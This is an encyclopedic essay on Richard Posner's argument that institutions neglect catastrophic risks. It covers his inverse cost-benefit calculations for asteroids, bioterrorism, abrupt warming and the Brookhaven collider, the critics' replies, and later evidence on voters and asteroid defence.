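# Richard Posner on why societies and institutions underweight catastrophic risk

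## What Posner claimed and how he tried to measure neglect

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge Richard Posner argued that governments and the public give far too little attention to disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. He tried to show that this neglect is real, estimate its size, and explain it. He restated the case in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

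Posner was a pioneer of law and economics, which applies economic theory to legal rules and institutions. He joined the University of Chicago law faculty in 1969 and sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, one level below the Supreme Court, from 1981 to 2017. The University of Chicago Law School (2026) credits him with about 3,300 judicial opinions. He died on 10 November 2026, aged 87. He had no scientific training, and he approached catastrophic risks much as he had approached accidents in his early work on negligence, by asking which precautions are worth their cost.

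### What counts as a catastrophe

Posner spoke about the book in March 2005 at Resources for the Future, a Washington think tank. Its account of the talk, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), describes his subject as events that threaten the entire global population or very large parts of it. The book's definition of catastrophic risk, which the economist Weitzman (2009) quotes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, adds that people believe the event to be very improbable and that the harm is "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. The term also covers the many such dangers whose probability is unknown. Later writers prefer "existential risk", which is narrower and covers only extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

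Posner sorted the dangers into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes, and intentional ones. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One*, a long review for economists, that Posner examined one from each group closely: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle collider, global warming, and bioterrorism. Posner set aside earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics as too small, and self-replicating nanomachines and hostile superintelligent machines as decades away.

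Posner did not stick to his threshold for catastrophe. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review in a Miami law journal, asked why an event that might kill a quarter of humanity should not count as catastrophic. Yet the asteroid strike in Posner's best-known calculation would kill about that share, his bioterrorist attack would kill 100 million Americans, and his abrupt-warming case is a permanent loss of a fifth of national income.

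The second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, covers the causes of neglect. Posner opened it by complaining that these dangers get less attention than race relations, the federal deficit or drug addiction. He did not think those problems trivial, but they cannot end in extinction. The table of contents divides the causes into cultural, psychological and economic factors. By Stone's account, Posner held that scientific vocabulary baffles laypeople, that the benefits of science make people eager to dismiss its dangers, and that the public stops listening after enough false prophecies of doom. He also held that people struggle to take seriously an event with no historical record, a difficulty he called "imagination cost" at the 2005 seminar. One economic cause is free riding, where a country enjoys a protection that others pay for. The 2008 chapter adds another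 cause, the short horizons of politicians with limited terms.

### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

Posner's explanation of neglect needed evidence that the neglect existed. He devised a test because he could not get that evidence from a budget. As he wrote in the second chapter, nobody had estimated what share of the federal government's roughly $120 billion in yearly research and development spending went to protection against catastrophic risks.

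The starting point is expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, usually per year. A disaster that would cost $100 billion and has one chance in a hundred of happening this year carries an expected loss of $1 billion. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis the analyst knows the probability P and the loss L, multiplies them, and compares the product with the price of prevention. For many catastrophes nobody knows P. Posner therefore turned the sum round. He took what the government actually spends against a disaster each year, divided it by the loss the disaster would cause, and read the result as the probability that the spending implies:

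P = yearly spending ÷ L

Society may be spending too little if independent evidence puts the true probability far above this figure, and too much if the evidence puts it far below.

He compared the procedure to working out the odds of a fire from the price of fire insurance. The comparison is loose, because an insurer sets a premium by estimating the odds, whereas Stone doubted that regulators consult cost-benefit analysis at all. The implied probability is best read as the odds at which the present budget would make sense, whether or not any official ever believed in them.

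The method also needs a dollar value for deaths. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death implicitly values a life at $7 million, which was the median estimate for an American worker when Posner wrote.

### The asteroid figures

NASA was spending about $3.9 million a year on a catalogue of asteroids that pass near the earth. Posner considered a strike by an object about two kilometres across that would kill 1.5 billion people. He valued each life at $2 million, well below the American figure, because such estimates rise with income and most people are poorer than Americans. The total loss would be $3,000 trillion. Dividing $3.9 million by that sum gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 769 million.

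Posner took the independent estimate, 1 in 250,000, from a British task force, and both Stone and Parson report it. At that probability, the danger was about 3,000 times likelier than the budget implied, and the expected loss was $12 billion a year. Insurance Journal (2017) was still using the $12 billion figure more than a decade later.

The journalist Ronald Bailey, who attended the 2005 seminar, reported different odds. In Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he says Posner put the odds of the same strike, with the same 1.5 billion deaths, at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. Those are the odds of a much bigger impact. Parson estimates that a ten-kilometre asteroid, enough to kill most or all people, hits once in 50 to 100 million years, and Posner's 2008 chapter uses 1 in 75 million a year for an object of that size. Bailey's own earlier article, Reason's *Earth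 Killers From Outer Space*, also supports higher odds for the smaller strike. It cites a NASA survey in which objects near two kilometres hit one to several times per million years and kill perhaps a quarter of the world's population, or about 1.5 billion people at the time. Most probably Posner in speaking, or Bailey in reporting, attached the odds of the extinction-size strike to the smaller one, so 1 in 250,000 is the figure to use. Even with Bailey's numbers, the odds implied by the budget would be some 8 to 15 times too low, so the discrepancy changes the size of the result but not its direction.

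Posner got a different answer for the extinction-size asteroid because he cut the value of a life to $50,000 for risks below one in a million, arguing that people will run very small risks for negligible benefits. He then doubled the world's population of six billion to allow for future generations, which gave a loss of $600 trillion. With a loss that size, NASA's budget implies odds of roughly 1 in 150 million, within a factor of three of the real odds, so the spending looks about right. Parson found none of the arguments for the cut persuasive. A constant value of life already implies that people will pay less to avoid a smaller risk, so the fact that they do is no reason to lower the value. At $2 million a life, the expected loss from extinction by asteroid would be about $320 million a year instead of $8 million, and NASA's spending would no longer look about right.

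### Bioterrorism and abrupt warming

Posner imagined the worst bioterrorist attack that seemed reasonably possible, one that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $7 million each, or $700 trillion in total, and raised this to $1 quadrillion to include collateral damage. Federal spending against such attacks was about $2 billion a year. Dividing the spending by the loss gives implied annual odds of 1 in 500,000. Posner commented in 2008 that the true figure is unknown but that this one "seems too low".

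For global warming, Posner ignored gradual change, which he expected cheaper technology to solve, and considered an abrupt shift that would permanently remove a fifth of US output. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the loss is $66.6 trillion. Posner divided spending of $1.7 billion by this loss to get the implied odds of the shift, which he gave as 1 in 388,000. Parson checked the division and found that Posner was wrong by a factor of ten, and that the odds should be about 1 in 39,000. The error was in the book, and Posner repeated it at the seminar, where Bailey recorded it without comment.

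| Disaster | Yearly spending | Assumed loss | Implied yearly odds | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, 1.5 billion deaths | $3.9 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 769 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Asteroid, extinction | $3.9 million | $600 trillion | about 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 to 100 million |
| Bioterrorism, 100 million US deaths | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |
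| Abrupt warming, US losses | $1.7 billion | $66.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 (corrected) | 1 in 100,000 to several in 10,000 (Parson) |

The correction matters because, of Posner's claims of underspending, the one about warming had the smallest margin. Parson also added about $3 billion of federal spending on climate technology, which Posner had left out, and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, which shrinks its present value. With these changes, the implied odds are about 1 in 10,000, within the range Parson thought realistic. The United States might therefore have been spending about the right amount on abrupt warming or, on the most cautious assumptions, as little as a tenth of that, so the calculation does not establish neglect.

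### Does the division measure neglect?

Parson's main objection is that Posner compares totals where an economist should compare margins. What matters for a budget is how much the next dollar would reduce the danger, and the total expected loss does not give that. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability of a disaster according to the rule P = k/E^a, where k is a constant and a measures how well the spending works: 1 per cent more money cuts the probability by about a per cent. Society does best when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. A little calculus puts that point at

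E/L = a × P

Posner's ratio E/L therefore equals the true probability only when a is exactly 1. If a is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of the remaining expected loss, and his method would show a tenfold shortfall where there was none. A disaster that nothing can prevent justifies no prevention budget, however terrible it is, and a danger that a cheap measure would remove completely justifies spending only the price of that measure.

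Posner acknowledged this in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, where he called a mismatch between implied and estimated odds "just a clue" and gave a counterexample to his own method. The $2 billion spent on biodefence might cut the yearly chance of a huge attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining expected loss would still be $100 billion, but spending more might achieve nothing, or even do harm, because each additional person who works with lethal pathogens could misuse them.

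The objection does less damage the larger the gap is. A factor of ten could easily result from a low a. For the two-kilometre asteroid the factor is 3,000, so NASA's budget would be correct under Parson's rule only if doubling it lowered the risk by about a fiftieth of one per cent. Doubling spending on the catalogue alone might have had so small an effect because, as Parson observed, nobody was spending anything on the means to deflect an asteroid once found. It is hard to believe the effect would be that small for a programme that paid for both the catalogue and the means of deflection.

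Bailey objected to Posner's spending figure. Posner counted only money labelled "biodefence", but intelligence work, military operations against terrorists, medical biotechnology and better communications also reduce the danger. Bailey guessed that, with everything included, Americans were already protecting themselves as if the odds of the great attack were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. He was right that related spending should count, as Parson's missing $3 billion for climate technology also shows, but his guess is too generous. Against a loss of $1 quadrillion, odds of 1 in 1,000 correspond to spending $1 trillion a year, more than the entire US defence budget of the time, and odds of 1 in 10,000 correspond to $100 billion. Most of that money would have been spent anyway for other reasons. Posner also pointed out a bias in the opposite direction. Biodefence guards against small attacks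 as well as enormous ones, so only part of the $2 billion should count.

Money may be the wrong measure for bioterrorism, because the responses under discussion (police powers, security rules for laboratories and limits on what scientists may publish) mainly restrict liberty. Parson noticed that Posner dropped his framework when he discussed them.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risk, raised a more basic difficulty. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he asked how anyone can know that society does too little about some risks and too much about others when nobody knows how big the risks are. The implied probability is informative only when compared with a separate estimate of the risk. Craters and telescopes provide one for asteroids, but for bioterrorism Posner had only his sense that 1 in 500,000 was too low,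 and Parson called his own range a guess.

Posner has a partial answer, because his method requires only a judgement on whether the probability is above a certain threshold, which is often easier than estimating the probability itself. Few people who had lived through the anthrax letters of 2001 would have put the chance of a catastrophic attack below 1 in 500,000 a year. But a widely shared hunch about an unprecedented event is weak evidence, particularly in a book about how badly people judge such events. The answer fails for abrupt warming, because the threshold is in the middle of the range of plausible probabilities.

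Weitzman drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same ignorance of the odds. He showed that when the probabilities of extreme outcomes are uncertain, the distribution of possible losses tends to have a "fat tail," meaning that the chance of ever worse results shrinks so slowly that the worst cases can dominate the expected loss. Not knowing the odds is then a reason for more concern, and equally a reason to distrust a calculation that derives a single probability from a single loss estimate. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, questioned judging disasters in isolation, which is how Posner judged them. According to the American Economic Association's summary of this work, the best policy is sometimes to prevent many smaller catastrophes and leave the worst one to chance.

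Parson concluded that the framework was a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless. He still accepted that the dangers are real and get too little attention for their gravity, and that there is a good case for doing more about them. His agreement rests mostly on the facts of each danger rather than on the common formula. The case is clearest for asteroids, where the probability is reasonably well known and hardly anyone but NASA was spending money. Even at Posner's lowest value of $50,000 for each of the 1.5 billion lives, the expected loss from a two-kilometre strike would be $300 million a year, more than seventy times what NASA spent.

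## Why tsunamis and asteroids were ignored

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed roughly a quarter of a million people soon after Posner's book came out. It was far too small to be a catastrophe in his sense, but he used it to illustrate how governments treat rare, destructive events. He made this argument a year later in a column for Project Syndicate.

If a tsunami that kills 250,000 people strikes about once every hundred years, it kills an average of 2,500 people a year, which is the number to weigh against the yearly cost of protection. Posner had simple measures in mind: teaching people on low coasts that tremors and a suddenly retreating sea are danger signs, sending warnings by radio, telephone and siren, and improving the emergency services. He did not put a dollar value on the deaths, but even at $50,000 a life, the low value he used for human extinction, the loss would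 be $125 million a year. Moving people inland would save more lives, but Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, thought it would usually cost more than it was worth.

Posner gave five reasons why governments had not bought the cheap protection. Two concern poor countries, which have weak and corrupt governments and free ride on richer countries. The other three also apply to rich countries.

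Posner wrote that people find it hard to think in probabilities and tend to "write off" low ones, so they give little support to precautions. Fischhoff's review in Issues in Science and Technology gives an everyday example. Perhaps 1 car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, so someone who judges each trip separately never notices that about 1 American in 100 dies in traffic.

Officials have what Posner called a high threshold of attention. Government is centralised, so a few people must deal with many matters, and they entirely ignore any risk that seems too small. As a result, nobody calculates the cost and benefit of the precaution, which would show it to be cheap.

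Politicians also have short time horizons. A disaster with a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year has about a 4 per cent chance of happening at least once in a four-year term, and about 63 per cent over a century. A leader who does nothing will therefore probably be out of office when the disaster comes.

This last argument best explains the neglect of measures that cost a lot now and protect people for decades, such as levees or a survey of asteroids. A short term gives a politician no reason to skip a precaution that costs money and gives protection in the same year, such as staffing a warning centre, because the yearly risk is the same during the term as after it. Posner could have added that a politician's loss is limited, because a leader who loses office over ten thousand deaths would lose no more over a billion.

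### New Orleans and the problem of hindsight

Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, added the New Orleans flood of 2005 to his examples. The Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of such a flood at 0.33 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over thirty years. The flood killed about 1/250 as many people as the tsunami, but it destroyed an enormous amount of property. Posner thought that stronger levees might have prevented it and that a better evacuation plan would have reduced the losses at little cost.

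The New Orleans flood helps to distinguish between the causes Posner proposes. Engineers knew the odds, and Hurricane Betsy had flooded parts of the city in 1965, so the neglect did not come from ignorance of the danger or from having to imagine something unprecedented. But the chance of the flood during a four-year term was only about 1.3 per cent, which fits both short political horizons and a high threshold of attention.

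Posner picked both examples after the disaster had happened, which makes the precautions look more obvious than they were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, discussed this hindsight bias in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in the same volume as Posner's. He described an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski based on a real lawsuit over a flood. Of the people given only the information the city had beforehand, 76 per cent thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city negligent for taking none. Instructing people to avoid hindsight made no difference.

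Before 2004, an official following Posner's advice would have had to protect against every danger that looked as serious as a tsunami, without knowing which would come first. That might have been affordable if each precaution was cheap, but it would have cost more than one warning system. This objection doesn't apply to the asteroid example, because no recent disaster led Posner to choose it.

### Imagination cost and disaster films

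Posner also blamed imagination cost. He said at Resources for the Future that dangers nobody has experienced are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results. The history of tsunami warnings fits this. The United States opened a warning centre for the Pacific in 1949, three years after a tsunami struck Hawaii, while the countries around the Indian Ocean built their system only after the 2004 tsunami.

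Yet people have often seen asteroids, plagues and murderous machines in films. Psychologists have found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit known as the availability heuristic. Disaster films provide many examples, so they ought to make people overestimate these dangers.

Posner thought that science fiction lulls people because the catastrophe so often fails to happen, according to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), a summary of a radio interview. His book gives a second explanation, as Fischhoff read it. People can picture the events well enough but struggle to grasp their probabilities, especially where there is no historical record. On this reading, imagination cost is mostly the effort of believing in a danger, and a film does little to reduce it.

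The point about films is a plausible conjecture. Yudkowsky also listed films in which the world is saved as one possible reason for inaction, but he noticed an opposite effect in journalists who mention the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case. A film might make its particular plot seem more likely while its ending makes the danger seem manageable.

The law professor Jeffrey Rosen raised a harder case for Posner in *Risky Business*, a review for Slate (Rosen, 2004). He cited a poll taken after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which people saw a 20 per cent chance that a terrorist attack would hurt them personally within a year. Rosen wrote that this could have come true only with an attack on that scale nearly every day. He understated the public's error, because a daily attack that killed 3,000 people would have killed about 1.1 million in a year, or 0.4 per cent of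 Americans. The public had hugely overrated an improbable danger, so people do not simply write off low probabilities.

*The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) offers a way to reconcile the two cases. When a danger arouses strong emotion, people attend to the outcome and ignore the odds. In an experiment by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some and 1 in a million for others. With a neutral description, the students offered more to remove the larger risk, but with a gruesome description of the cancer, they offered about the same for either. When a danger is unfamiliar and hard to imagine, people instead focus on its tiny probability and ignore the size of the loss. Berger and colleagues call this consequence neglect and use Posner's asteroid as their example.

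This accounts for both terrorism and asteroids, but it is more a classification than a theory, because it doesn't reliably predict whether a new danger will cause panic or indifference. Posner's claim holds more narrowly, for dangers that have neither happened recently nor frightened people much.

### What voters reward

Politicians' incentives are easier to study, because election results are recorded. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the vote for the president's party in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for each county's fixed characteristics and for national conditions in each election year. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparing for disasters.

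Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When this spending rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

They also estimated that 1 per cent more preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.105 per cent. That figure is the *a* in Parson's rule, under which the best budget equals *a* times the remaining expected loss. By that rule, preparedness spending should have been about a tenth of the damage, but it was about a seventieth. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but even at the low end of the range the government was spending too little. At least for ordinary storms and floods, this is better evidence of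 neglect than Posner's division could provide.

The results fit Posner's conclusion better than his reasoning. He supposed that politicians gamble on leaving office before a disaster happens. In these elections, disaster damage did not significantly reduce the vote for the president's party, though the estimated loss of votes was larger for damage in the last year before the election. A president who neglected precautions and then paid out generous relief had little to fear from voters even if the disaster happened before he left office.

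Short horizons do not explain the voters' behaviour either, because even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes. Money paid directly to individuals did win votes, but relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no more effect than preparedness did. Voters seem to have rewarded help they received personally, and protection against a catastrophe can almost never take that form.

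A later policy brief, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, disputes the usual reading of such evidence. It argues that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparation and could gain votes by funding it. If so, part of the political obstacle is that politicians misjudge voters, which is much easier to correct than a defect in how people think.

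### How people judge extinction

Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran such experiments for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because killing everyone also destroys the whole human future.

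Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but only about a quarter judged it uniquely bad in the plain version of the question, because they were thinking mainly of the immediate deaths. The share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers described a very good and long-lasting future for the survivors.

Posner's account doesn't easily explain this finding. He concentrated on why people dismiss the probability of a catastrophe, but these participants took the catastrophe as given and still left out much of what it would destroy. He gave future generations almost as little weight in his own calculations, only doubling the present population to account for them.

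Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, extended the questions to how likely people think extinction is and how much preventing it matters. In a 2023 preprint by the same four psychologists, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at about 5 per cent. Respondents thought the chance would have to reach about 30 per cent before prevention deserved to be the highest priority. People who give such answers accept a rather high probability of extinction but still rank the danger alongside other social problems, much as Posner complained in 2004. Respondents had nothing at stake, however, so their answers may not show how seriously they take the number.

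### Yudkowsky, Posner and the older psychology

In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky (chapter 5) and Posner (chapter 9) both argue that people discount disasters they have not lived through, and both use floods as an example. Yudkowsky does not cite Posner and did not need to, since the idea long predates both chapters. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates wrote that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. This is close to what Posner, more than forty years later, called "imagination cost".

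The availability heuristic comes from a 1973 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Later in the decade, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and others applied it to causes of death and found that people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The errors closely tracked which deaths newspapers reported.

Yudkowsky describes experiments that Posner's short account lacks, including some about the size of a harm rather than its probability. In one study, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to remove it. Posner's method multiplies the number of deaths by a value for each life, but the public evidently doesn't value harms in proportion to their size.

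Yudkowsky also describes how groups fail to react to an emergency. In an experiment where smoke came under a door, 75 per cent of people who were alone reported it, but only 10 per cent did so when they were with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to decide whether there is an emergency, and everyone else is trying to look calm. Posner adds institutional causes that Yudkowsky barely mentions, such as terms of office, budgets and overloaded officials. Without them it is hard to see why a government with expert advisers should repeat the mistakes of an individual.

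Fischhoff wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that Posner's conclusions from this research often differed from his own reading of the literature. He added that it was not always clear how the references supported those conclusions, and that Posner seemed to give equal weight to sources of very different quality. He wanted scholars from other fields to distinguish a statistical review of all the research on a topic from a single experiment, and both from an essay or a polemic. He credited Posner with avoiding the common error among legal scholars of citing such research to show that people are irrational. Posner wrote only that mental capacity is limited and that people need something to direct their attention.

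Fischhoff's complaint weakens Posner's psychological explanation more than his political one. A review of the research would have qualified the general rule that people write off low probabilities, and Rosen's poll shows that the rule needs qualifying.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz objected to both halves. In The New York Review of Books he called Posner's view of human behaviour "sociologically thin", because it contains only individuals who calculate, well or badly, and no societies. Geertz saw disasters as social events. The tsunami drew world powers into a separatist conflict in Sumatra and a civil war in Sri Lanka, and he thought such circumstances determine how people understand a calamity and respond to it. Posner did allow for some differences between countries. He wrote that poor countries often have weak governments and spend less per head on avoiding disasters, which may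 help to explain why the Pacific had a warning system and the Indian Ocean did not. But these differences in wealth and competence leave out the history and politics that Geertz had in mind. The detailed studies of past disasters that Geertz recommended would cover both, though they offer limited help with an event that has never happened.

### Asteroid defence since 2004

Posner feared that NASA's survey of large asteroids would take another decade, but it went faster. By about 2010 astronomers had found 90 per cent of the near-earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and they have now found more than 95 per cent. None of these has a significant chance of hitting the earth in the next hundred years. The small budget that Posner criticised was enough to remove most of the worry about the largest asteroids, which supports Parson's objection that the size of a danger does not determine how much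 it costs to deal with. The budget may still have been imprudent, because nobody had a tested way to deflect an asteroid if the survey had found one heading for the earth.

In September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by deliberately crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission cost about $325 million. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly twelve hours by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

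By the mid-2020s NASA's budget for planetary defence had grown to more than $250 million a year. Most of it was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope whose sunshade was ready in October 2026 (NASA 2026). The telescope will look mainly for asteroids wider than 140 metres, of which astronomers have found fewer than half. One of these could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity.

Work on asteroid risk grew after events that people could see. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA set its target for finding the kilometre-wide asteroids. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, and NASA opened a planetary defence office in 2016. This pattern fits imagination cost well. It fits short political horizons less well, because several administrations paid for a telescope that would bring them no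 benefit in office. An organised profession also supported the work, wanted the telescopes and could state the odds, which is the kind of social fact that Geertz found lacking in Posner's account.

Under the new system, officials acted quickly on a small probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the earth. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, large enough to wreck a city. In January 2025 astronomers put the chance of an impact in December 2032 above 1 per cent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning. The estimate peaked at about 3 per cent in February, and further observations reduced it almost to zero within days. The same 1 per cent threshold applies to any object wider than ten metres, however large. A kilometre-wide asteroid with a 1-in-1,000 chance of impact would therefore not trigger a warning, even though the expected loss would be far greater.

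## Scientific illiteracy in law and the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The physicists best able to judge whether it was dangerous wanted it to run, so they had an incentive to play down the risk. Astronomers who warn about asteroids have the opposite incentive, since they are usually asking for telescopes they want anyway. Posner used the collider case to argue that scientists need outside supervision and that lawyers know too little science to provide it.

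The law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the alarm began almost by accident. *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned that it might produce "strangelets", though he thought a disaster implausible. Reporters took up the subject anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

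### The strangelet scenario

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays. Some theorists have suggested that matter containing many quarks of all three kinds might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter, and nobody has found one.

A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus. This would briefly make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres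 in radius, possibly after an explosion like a supernova.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the published version of the Brookhaven review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster involving strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, strangelets small enough for a collider to make must last long enough to come to rest, they must be negatively charged, and the collisions must be able to produce them. The researchers thought each condition unlikely, especially the last. A strangelet is cold and the collision is extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. From the rate at which earlier accelerators formed small nuclei, they estimated the chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup> over the collider's ten-year life.

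### What the Moon and the stars can prove

Both teams also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which have struck the Moon for about 5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years. The bound depends on which natural collisions count as similar to the collider's. The chance is at most 1 in 50 billion if collisions between iron nuclei at the energies of older accelerators count, but the Moon's survival provides no bound if only nuclei as heavy as gold at the collider's full energy count.

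Dar and colleagues had noticed a weakness in the Moon argument. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so any strangelet flies off at great speed and probably breaks up, whereas the collider's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The observed number limits the risk to 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this bound has a gap too, because a strangelet might survive long enough to start consuming the earth but decay before a star could form around it.

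In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected to the conclusions the physicists drew from these numbers. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. A yearly risk of 1 in 500 million would make the earth's destruction more likely than not over that period. The first version of the Brookhaven review had said that a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 over ten years left "a comfortable margin of error".

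Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population. With six billion people, a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also applied British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that kills a handful of people below 1 in a million. Scaled up to an accident that kills everyone on earth, the same standard requires a yearly risk far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

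After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven physicists removed the reassuring phrases, tightened their bounds tenfold and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They based their case on theory. Kent knew of no attempt by the laboratory to get new authorisation based on the revised argument, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

### Posner's calculation

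All these results are upper bounds rather than estimates, so they are consistent with a risk of exactly zero. Posner needed a single probability, however, and chose 1 in 10 million a year, a figure between those of the two teams. The Brookhaven figure behind this choice, 1 in 5 million, matches one of the revised bounds, 1 in 500,000 over ten years, converted to a yearly rate, though Parson thought it came from a superseded draft. Later accounts disagree partly because some confuse yearly and ten-year figures.

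Posner assumed that the collider would cost $1.7 billion and produce benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth $8.53 today:

Benefits: $250 million × 8.53 = about $2.1 billion

Net benefit, ignoring the risk: $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion = about $400 million

Expected loss: $600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year, and $60 million × 8.53 = about $500 million

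Accounting for the risk therefore turns a gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed probability, as the table shows for each of the physicists' bounds.

| Evidence for the bound | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths | Expected loss, valued as Posner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | $10,000 |
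| Supernovae | 1 in 50 million | 120 | $10 million |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | $1 billion |
| Moon, iron nuclei, full energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | $5 billion |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei, full energy | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The other inputs are just as uncertain. Parson noted that if the benefits were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would not be worth building even if it carried no risk, and Posner suspected that the true benefit was close to zero. The $600 trillion figure depends on his low value of $50,000 a life. At $2 million a life, every loss in the table is forty times greater, and even the supernova bound implies a loss of about $400 million, enough to cancel the whole net benefit. Parson expected people to decide such a question by how they weigh caution against the pursuit of knowledge, and to choose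 the numbers afterwards.

The biggest uncertainty is how far to trust the theory. If the chance really is 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>, the expected loss is far less than a cent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply use such a number. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

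P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

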